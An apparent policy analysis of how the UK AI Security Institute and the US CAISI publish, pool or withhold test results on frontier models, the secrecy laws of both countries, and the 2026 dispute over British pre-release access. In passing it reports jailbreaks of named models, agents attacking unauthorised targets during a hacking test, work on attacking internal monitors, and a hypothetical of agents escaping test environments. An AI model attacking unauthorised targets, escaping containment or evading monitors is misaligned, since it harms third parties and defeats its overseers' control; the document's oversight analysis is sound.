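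The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools far more evidence, from two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It shows, for instance, that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. A policymaker deciding how fast to strengthen the country's defences can use a pooled trend like this without knowing which model scored what, but a customer choosing between two products needs the score for each.

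Anonymity also protects the developer whose system performs worst. In the same report, the institute compared how long two systems' biological safeguards withstood attack, but did not say whose systems they were. It had sensible reasons not to name the weaker one, because attackers would have known which system to try and the developer might have become less willing to cooperate. The first reason weakens once the developer has replaced the system, but the second does not.

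The AI Security Institute later publishes some of its withheld results in pooled form. In July 2026 it published hacking test results for two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using internal tests from 2025 for comparison. It found that the two models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

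Whether UK AISI names models or pools their results seems to depend partly on the subject. In its website's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, those on named frontier models since 2025 concern hacking or alignment. None is about whether a named model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The institute can describe a simulated network attack without revealing much, but details of a weapons test are more dangerous to publish. Work on companies' internal systems also tends to be published without naming the companies. The institute's summary of its July 2026 post on attacking internal monitors refers only to "frontier AI companies".

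### Results that appear only in system cards

UK AISI's findings on the safeguards of named products have been published mainly by the developers. The most recent clear example is the passage on universal jailbreaks in the system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that passage, as well as those on UK AISI's work in the 2025 system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. All three contain unwelcome findings, so bad news can be published this way, but the company decides how much detail to give and what to put next to it.

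The company can also change the text. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. It clarified how it had designed its tests and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revision made the card more cautious, and OpenAI recorded it in a public change log. An institute whose findings appear only in a company's system card does not have the same control over how they are presented.

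### CAISI's published and unpublished evaluations

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. It adds that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Outsiders can't repeat tests on these versions, so a public statement from CAISI about the results would be particularly useful.

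CAISI has published very little of this work. Since June 2025, when the centre took its present form, it has released at least six reports on particular models or groups of models:

- several DeepSeek models, in September 2025;
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025;
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026;
- Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in July 2026;
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also in July 2026 and jointly with UK AISI;
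- Z.ai's GLM-5.3, after the model's release in August 2026.

All six reports concern Chinese models, and no known report is devoted to an American one. There may be more, because the list of updates on NIST's website omits at least one report, on Kimi K2 Thinking.

CAISI's six published evaluations probably don't all belong to the 40 or more that NIST counts. NIST's figure appears to cover work under agreements with developers, and CAISI did not need an agreement to test a Chinese model that it could download. The two joint reports of 2024 may be the only full reports from those 40 or more evaluations, which would put the published share at 5% or less. The companies' accounts from 2025 add a few findings. Unpublished results may still be useful inside government, since NIST describes experts from several agencies taking part in evaluations and the agreements allow classified testing.

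According to NIST, CAISI is to assess the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems, so its mandate does not explain the lack of reports on American ones.

CAISI's reports do include American models as comparisons. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it published scores for GPT-5, including 73.5% on Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges that its staff had used in 2024. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released four months earlier, mentioned CAISI's tests of the model but not their results. CAISI may have obtained the published scores separately, from the public version of the model.

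An appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report about a Chinese product, includes results for American models that depended on privileged access. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards taking over the target. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters disabled, which ordinary users cannot do, and Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general release.

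A government body can check a developer's claims in public by printing them next to its own findings, as CAISI did with Z.ai's claims in the same report. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have been in its training data.

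CAISI seems to have tested GLM-5.2 fairly. It used the settings Z.ai recommended and a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%. It also reproduced two of the company's published results to check that its setup worked. Some of its findings were favourable. For example, none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails or documents.

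CAISI had no withheld information from Z.ai, so this was not attestation. The same format of claim and verdict would come very close to attestation if it covered an American developer that had given CAISI its unpublished test results. CAISI is not known to have published anything of the kind.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. CAISI can test a downloadable model without anyone's consent, while its agreements with American developers may restrict what it publishes. Or the government may be more interested in showing that Chinese models lag behind. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the American lead at roughly eight months.

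CAISI's treatment of OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download, counts slightly against the first explanation. CAISI included gpt-oss in the Kimi K2 Thinking comparison, where it scored 49.5% on Cybench against Kimi K2 Thinking's 40%, but is not known to have given it a report of its own. However, gpt-oss was well behind GPT-5 and may not have seemed worth a report. UK AISI's posts also show that confidential access does not always rule out naming an American model.

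### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published their first known joint report on a named model since 2024. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. The main finding of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest leading models.

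| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The detailed results are more worrying than the summary. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. No model had finished it until Mythos Preview did in April, and Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is slightly better than that of the second-best model in the April test. The institutes could have led with the finding that a model anyone would soon be able to download was almost as good at this test as the best models had been in the spring. They did report that Kimi K3 had finished the test, and wrote that doing so was no longer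 "exclusive to a small set of models", but they left its success out of their opening summary.

The institutes were right to call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot AI's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score on that test had also risen to 24%, from 21.4% in the report CAISI had published six days earlier. The difference is nearly three times the standard error in the earlier report, so the institutes had probably changed something in the setup. It is still much too small to affect the comparison with the strongest models.

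### The record since 2025

The table lists the known results since mid-2025. A finding is "unwelcome" if it shows weak safeguards, misbehaviour, or performance worse than rivals' or than the developer claimed. A high hacking score alone does not count. A dash means the institute's public listing gives the subject of the test but not the finding.

| Model | Institute | Model released | Result published | Form | Unwelcome to the developer? |
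|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI | Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 | OpenAI's system card | Yes, jailbreaks |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | OpenAI's system card | Yes, an unfixed jailbreak |
| DeepSeek models | CAISI | Jan–Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | Named report | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot and two older models | UK AISI | Nov 2025 (Opus 4.5) | Nov 2025 | Named post | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Named report | Partly: best Chinese model, behind American ones |
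| More than 30 systems | UK AISI | Various | Dec 2025 | Pooled | No developer singled out for criticism |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Limited access, Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | Named post | No |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | By Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | Named post | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | By Apr 2026 | May 2026 | Named report | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | UK AISI | Limited access | May 2026 | Named post | No |
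| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Jul 2026 | Jul 2026 | OpenAI's system card | Yes, jailbreaks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Jun 2026 | Jul 2026 | Named report | Partly |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | By Jun 2026 | Jul 2026 | Named post | Partly: behind, but catching up |
| Kimi K3 | Both | Jul 2026 | Jul 2026 | Named report | Yes |
| Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | By Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | Named incident report | Yes |
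| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Aug 2026 | After mid-Aug 2026 | Named report | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 | Named post | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Nov and Sep 2026 | Dec 2026 | Named report | No |

UK AISI has twice published clearly unwelcome findings about American companies on its own site, in August and September 2026. The only unwelcome findings in CAISI's own reports have been about Chinese companies, which do not supply it with unreleased models and so cannot retaliate by withdrawing them.

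The table cannot show how often either institute withholds damaging findings, because nobody outside has seen the unpublished results. It would look the same whether UK AISI had suppressed three damaging findings for each one it published or had left out only dull results. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations but published few reports. It may well have found that most models behaved as their developers claimed and seen no reason to write this up.

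There are also too few cases to show whether UK AISI became more willing to publish unwelcome findings in the summer of 2026. Both of its unwelcome reports concern agents attacking unauthorised targets, and the institute described the July incident as the first time it had seen such risks so clearly in the real world. It may have been just as willing in 2025 but had nothing comparable to report.

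## Legal limits on what the institutes may say

The law explains some of the institutes' silence but leaves them a good deal of freedom to disclose information. Some laws ban officials from revealing certain information. Others only let an agency refuse public requests for documents, which it can usually still publish voluntarily.

The US Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) do not in themselves forbid disclosure. Section 78 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 similarly preserves public bodies' existing powers to publish.

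### What American law forbids

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. The Act, found in the U.S. Code under *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes it a crime for officials to reveal certain business information they learn through their work. Besides trade secrets, the text reproduced by LII, Cornell University's legal reference site, lists "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A filter's threshold is part of a process, and a redacted incident probably concerns a company's operations. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job.

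Prosecutions for disclosing confidential information are rare. TRAC's page of federal enforcement statistics, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year. Even so, few civil servants would risk their careers to correct a company's press release.

The Act also covers what officials learn through "any examination or investigation", according to the text in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*. It can therefore apply to CAISI's own test findings if they reveal something about a developer's secret processes, as well as to documents the developer handed over.

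But the ban applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law". In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that this authority could come from a statute or from a regulation properly based on one. A CAISI director's own decision to be more open would not be enough. Getting the developer's consent is simpler, because information its owner has agreed to publish is no longer secret. When CAISI confirmed in September 2025 that its work had led to security improvements, OpenAI and Anthropic had already described those improvements on their own websites.

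Classification bans disclosure more strictly but covers a narrower range of information. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and its release could be expected to damage national security. A developer's incident file does not become classified just because a CAISI employee has read it, but the government's assessment of the file might be classified. The order also forbids officials to classify information merely to spare a person, company or agency embarrassment. Leaking national defence secrets can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act.

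The White House order of June 2026 requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements "support testing in classified environments". Officials can clear an unclassified summary of such work, as they presumably did before the NSA's public warning about encryption in December 2026. But whoever controls the classified information decides whether to clear a summary, and that may not be CAISI.

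### What American agencies may refuse to release

Exemption 4 of FOIA lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that came from outside the government and is privileged or confidential. For decades, whether information counted as "confidential" depended largely on how much harm disclosing it would do.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that an agency show substantial competitive harm to treat information as confidential. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop took in food stamps. The trial judge found the predicted harm to the shops speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that information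 is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* still advises agencies to consider whether it was given. An agency can give the assurance explicitly, for instance in a letter or a notice on its website, or infer it from how the government has treated similar information.

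A developer's unpublished test results would easily meet this standard. But *Argus Leader* changed less for CAISI than for agencies that require companies to submit information. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that information supplied voluntarily was confidential if its owner did not customarily publish it. Developers give CAISI their material voluntarily, so the older rule would also have protected most of it.

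In a 2023 case about the suppliers of execution drugs, the same court ruled that information is not "commercial" under Exemption 4 merely because its release might hurt someone's business. The exemption would therefore not cover an incident file just because the incident made the developer look bad. The developer would probably reply that the file also describes how it trains or runs a commercial product, and it might well be right.

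The information must also come from outside the government. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York held that the Federal Reserve's records of its emergency loans were not "obtained" from the borrowing banks. By the same reasoning, a score that CAISI measured itself is not obtained from the developer, although a report on that score could include confidential details that the developer submitted.

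In practice, Exemption 4 often works as a ban on disclosure. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the appeals court in Washington held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. CAISI therefore normally needs separate legal authority to release a document that falls within the exemption.

The developer also gets a chance to object. *Disclosure of Government Information*, the Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009 version), requires the department to follow a special procedure before releasing business information under FOIA. Such procedures normally include notifying the company, which can then go to court to stop the release. The rules' definition of a submitter includes foreign governments, so the procedure could also cover business information that CAISI received from Britain.

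An agency can avoid much of this by announcing in advance what it will publish. The Department of Justice says information loses its confidential character if the agency told the company beforehand that it intended to make the information public. CAISI could therefore state in each agreement that it will publish a short verdict on the developer's main safety claims. Exemption 4 does not prevent CAISI from asking for this term, though a developer could refuse to sign.

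### Whether CAISI's agreements are research agreements

A separate secrecy rule applies to cooperative research and development agreements, known as CRADAs. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project. The statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, has two provisions on secrecy:

- The laboratory must not disclose confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner.
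- The laboratory's director may protect certain results of the joint research for up to five years, including from FOIA requests. The results must be of a kind that would have been confidential if the partner had supplied them.

The first is a ban that would add little to the protection developers already have under Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. The second is discretionary, but it would matter more because it could cover results that CAISI produced itself.

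The public evidence suggests that CAISI's agreements with frontier developers are not CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which announced the first two in August 2024, called each one a memorandum of understanding. The spokesperson Axios quoted in May 2026 used the same term for the renegotiated versions. NIST does use the term CRADA when it applies, as it does on its website for CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

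The statute defines a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) by what the parties do, so joint testing of an unreleased model could qualify whatever the agreement is called. NIST has not published the texts of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and in its May 2026 announcement it calls them only "agreements". But without evidence of a CRADA, the five-year rule is a poor explanation for CAISI's silence about American models. Even if the rule did apply, CAISI could choose not to use it.

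### What British law forbids

British officials who receive a developer's secrets owe the developer a common-law duty of confidence. In *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), the court set out the usual test for a breach. The information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that implied secrecy, and the recipient must have used it without permission, normally to the owner's detriment.

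UK AISI can owe a developer a duty of confidence without a contract. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is "not legally binding", but this does not free UK AISI to publish what OpenAI tells it in confidence. A developer could ask a court to block publication or award damages. A breach of confidence is not a crime, and Britain has no general equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act, which carries criminal penalties.

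The duty also has a public-interest defence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made police breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because faulty machines could lead to wrongful convictions. If a developer assured the public that its filter worked while its own unpublished tests showed that it didn't, UK AISI would have a serious argument for saying so, although a court might ask whether a private warning to ministers would have been enough.

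The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain disclosures about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and some matters related to crime punishable by up to two years in prison. For most civil servants, a disclosure about security, defence or international relations is an offence only if it is damaging. Members of the intelligence services, and people whom a minister has formally notified, commit an offence if they reveal anything about security or intelligence that they learned in that role, even if it causes no harm.

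A company's trade secret does not become an official secret just because the company shares it with the government. But one provision covers information whose disclosure is likely to result in a crime, which could plausibly include a working method for bypassing a biological weapons filter.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Shayler* (2002). But it prohibits only disclosures made without lawful authority, and civil servants have that authority when they act in accordance with their official duty. A civil servant who published a statement with UK AISI's proper approval would normally have lawful authority, but a worried employee who leaked information would not.

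### What British agencies may refuse to release

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to ask public bodies for information they hold. The Act covers the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as part of a government department. According to AISI's government webpage, that department has been the Cabinet Office since July 2026.

Most of the relevant exemptions are subject to a public-interest test. Even if an exemption applies, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

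| Section | What it covers | Public-interest test? | Possible use at UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes | Test questions about weapons |
| 27 | Harm to international relations; confidential information from another state | Yes | Unpublished results from CAISI |
| 36 | Harm to the conduct of public affairs, in a minister's reasonable opinion | Yes | Frank internal advice about a model |
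| 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence | No | A developer's unredacted report |
| 43 | Trade secrets; harm to commercial interests | Yes | The design of a filter |

Section 41 is less absolute than it appears in the table, because it applies only if the developer could win a claim for breach of confidence, and a good public-interest defence would defeat that claim. The public interest therefore still matters, but the default under section 41 is secrecy, whereas under the other four sections it is disclosure.

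Section 41 also does not cover information that UK AISI produced itself, so the institute would need another exemption to withhold its own test scores. Section 41 may not cover its confidentiality agreements with developers either. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that a contract between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair was not information that the council had obtained from Ryanair, because the two had negotiated it. Someone who asked for UK AISI's agreement with a developer could cite that ruling. The institute would probably then rely on section 43, which would require it to weigh the public interest.

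Section 23, an exemption not listed in the table, could be harder to overcome. It covers information that a public body received from the intelligence agencies or that relates to them, and in most cases it has no public-interest test. The National Archives used it to refuse a request connected with intelligence records, and noted that it covers information supplied "directly or indirectly". The NCSC, which advises UK AISI on hacking, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. UK AISI could therefore withhold the NCSC's comments on a model under section 23, even if it could not justify withholding its own comments.

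### How governments have answered requests

Neither government is known to have published a response to a request about the institutes' unpublished test results or a named developer's withheld documents. The known requests concern less sensitive matters.

In September 2024 someone asked about an invitation-only conference that the British institute was organising in San Francisco. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied a week later. Its *Response* (2024) explained how the institute had chosen its guests and who would pay for their travel, but withheld the guests' names as personal data. The requester complained that part of the answer was too vague, and DSIT provided more information in October. The same month, DSIT disclosed part of the information about the declared interests of two government advisers, Matt Clifford and Saul Klein, who held shares in the AI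 company Faculty Science.

In 2026 the consultancy Valliance requested information about the government's memorandum with OpenAI and learned that the technology department had not carried out any trials under it. UKTN reported this in *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026), seven months after the memorandum was announced. The answer concerned the government's use of OpenAI's technology, not UK AISI's model tests, but it shows that a request can reveal how little a publicised agreement has produced.

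The closest known British case on national security also came from DSIT. Someone had asked for information about the 2024 general election, and the department withheld a report under section 24. It released the report with redactions while the ICO, which regulates freedom of information, was investigating. In November, the ICO (2025) rejected the complaint about what was still withheld.

In the United States, the most relevant freedom-of-information requests concern the secret framework for reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) includes letters to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the White House science office, dated 7 August. The group also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government and industry clearinghouse for software flaws, and requested a list describing each document the government withheld and why.

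According to Bot Mutiny's account of the later lawsuit, the government withheld every relevant record, including messages naming the partners cleared to receive new models early. It withheld those messages in part on the ground that the names came from customer lists companies had submitted. An official decision can thus become partly secret because it relied on material from a company.

Neither country's law would let someone force an institute to make an attestation, because both laws give access to existing records and do not require an agency to form an opinion. If a UK AISI employee had already written a memo saying that a redacted passage supported the developer's claim, someone could request the memo, but the institute would not have to write one in response to a request.

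### What the law leaves to choice

Both institutes could publish more without revealing anything confidential. Each could say how many models it tested in a year, how many of the flaws it reported were still unfixed, and whether developers may review its drafts. UK AISI could publish its own judgements of products that anyone can use. CAISI has done this for Chinese models, and no American statute requires it to treat released American models differently if its findings do not rely on confidential information.

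Governments also publish sensitive advice when they want to. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office released a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham the day before. If someone had requested a letter like this under the Freedom of Information Act, officials could have considered withholding it as internal advice, but no exemption obliged them to keep it secret.

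### A worked example

Suppose a developer states publicly that none of its AI agents escaped from a test environment last year. Its risk report describes the search for such incidents, but the developer has redacted that passage. An official at one of the institutes has read the full version. May the official say that the redacted passage supports the developer's claim, without revealing the passage?

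If the passage contains classified information, the official needs clearance from whoever controls it, even for a single sentence. Otherwise the statement is probably lawful in both countries, as long as the institute has approved it and no agreement with the developer forbids it. The developer has already told the public that no agent escaped, and the official adds only that the unpublished evidence is consistent with that claim, which reveals almost nothing about how the developer conducts its searches. In Britain, the developer would also struggle to show that the statement had harmed it.

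An official who says "the redacted passage does not support the company's claim" also reveals none of the text, but does reveal that the developer's evidence is weaker than its public statement, which the developer was keeping private. The Trade Secrets Act covers information about a company's operations made known "in any manner or to any extent", so a CAISI lawyer would have good reason to worry. A British official would have more freedom to say this, because the public-interest defence could apply if the false claim concealed a serious danger.

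The law therefore makes it safer for an institute to confirm a developer's claim than to contradict it. No court is known to have ruled on either kind of statement, and a CAISI lawyer might defend a contradiction by arguing that it reveals no secret if it says only that the claim is false. But a cautious institute would probably publish confirmations and withhold contradictions, so readers would hear nothing from it about false claims.

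More detail increases the legal risk. The statement "The passage describes three attempted escapes, all of which failed" would be much more useful to the public than a short verdict, but it discloses part of the passage. An institute that answered every question about a passage would eventually reveal it, even if each answer were only yes or no. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions could distinguish among about a million versions of a hidden text.

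The institute could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on the possible verdicts with the developer before it reads any of the evidence. The developer would consent in writing to the institute publishing one of three statements: the evidence supports the claim, it does not support the claim, or the institute cannot tell. The developer would then have no reasonable expectation that an unfavourable verdict would stay private, and the official would not need to rely on an untested defence. No statute in either country prohibits such a clause or obliges a developer to accept it.

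## Diplomatic limits and the 2026 dispute over British access

Even a developer that agreed to such a clause might be unable to give UK AISI the evidence. Most of the leading models the institute tests come from American companies, and in 2026 the US government intervened more than once to limit who could receive them. British access therefore depends on the US government as well as the companies.

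### The partnership of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a more detailed basis for the cooperation both countries had promised when they announced their institutes. In a written statement to UK Parliament (2024), Donelan listed planned joint work, including a shared approach to evaluating models and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The institutes went further that autumn, testing two models before release.

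The memorandum also covers passing information between the institutes. The American press release, reproduced in WKGC's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, promises "information-sharing, close cooperation, and expert personnel exchanges". The governments said they would share technical research on safety and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

That is a statement of intent and does not override either country's secrecy laws. CAISI would normally still need the developer's consent or other legal authority to send its confidential files to London, and British officials would have an extra reason to keep files from another state secret. The partnership is therefore more useful for informing the two institutes than the public.

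The memorandum also does not guarantee British access to American models. UK AISI gets that access from the companies, which have to follow American law and have good reason to listen to the White House.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic revoked access to both models. The government let access resume only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

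It is unclear whether the directive applied to UK AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing the models to "any foreign national". Read literally, that includes British civil servants. But export controls often make exceptions for allied governments, and no known public account says whether Anthropic had to end the institute's access.

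UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked real targets during a hacking test. But the restrictions had ended by mid-July and the institute discovered the incident on 28 July, so the tests may all have taken place after the restrictions ended. The directive probably covered UK AISI formally, but there is no evidence that it interrupted any testing, and any interruption was probably short.

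### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and Anthropic limits it to vetted people and organisations. The company reported that the new model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released.

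UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's summary of a Financial Times report. The institute could presumably still try Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but the filters would have hidden much of the hacking ability it most needed to measure.

American testers did get access to the model. METR (2026) reports ten business days of access, including to the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. The company was therefore willing to show outsiders a good deal, and nationality seems to have decided who got access. But METR was studying the model's ability to carry out AI research, so its work did not replace a British hacking test. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved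 the final text.

Anthropic's only public explanation was in its launch announcement, which said that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. This implies that officials had some say over who received the model, but not that they had told Anthropic to exclude the British. In July The Next Web had relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily.

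Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the exclusion raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. OpenAI's behaviour that week does not fit such a trend, since the company let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September.

Asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Readers could not tell from that sentence that the institute had missed a major model.

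### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, Stan writes. Donald Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York two days before the report.

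A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, a reason that also appears in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The second was that the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

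The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software threatens anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional user adds some risk of a leak. But a small team of government testers adds very little risk if the company is about to sell the model to the public. The second reason concerns who gets access first, and would apply even to a harmless model.

The claim that this was established policy is hard to check. Axios reported that the same office had helped make the June request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Yet UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards up to its launch and tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both tests would fit an American-first policy if US agencies had already finished their own, but the order of testing is not public.

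*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If that is right, UK AISI could no longer test them before release by the time Politico published its story. A request to wait has the same effect as a refusal if the company releases the model as soon as the American tests end.

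It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the date of the request is not public. Either officials had made the request by the end of August, or Anthropic withheld the model before they asked.

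A company can legally refuse a request. But the same government had restricted two of Anthropic's models three months earlier, so Anthropic had good reason to treat this request as an order. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. His statement was more informative than the Cabinet Office's because it made clear that no British tests supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.1. Without it, readers might have assumed that the institute had tested the model and found nothing worth publishing.

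### The reversal and British access since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary of the report, UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the restriction may have been wider than it first appeared.

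The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the reversal as letting developers give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal did not oblige any company to share its models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, with 40 days between the model's release and the reported reversal. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five new models in that time, so even a short interruption can cover several releases.

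Neither government is known to have explained why Washington changed its position. Britain does not seem to have promised to stop talking about regulation. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also said that UK AISI would help to shape technical standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Trump, by contrast, has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

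UK AISI has tested new American models since then. On 1 December it published results from hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November. The tests required OpenAI's cooperation, because ordinary users cannot switch off the model's safeguards. The best evidence of renewed early access came a day later in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-deployment testing of models including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

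| Model | Released in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
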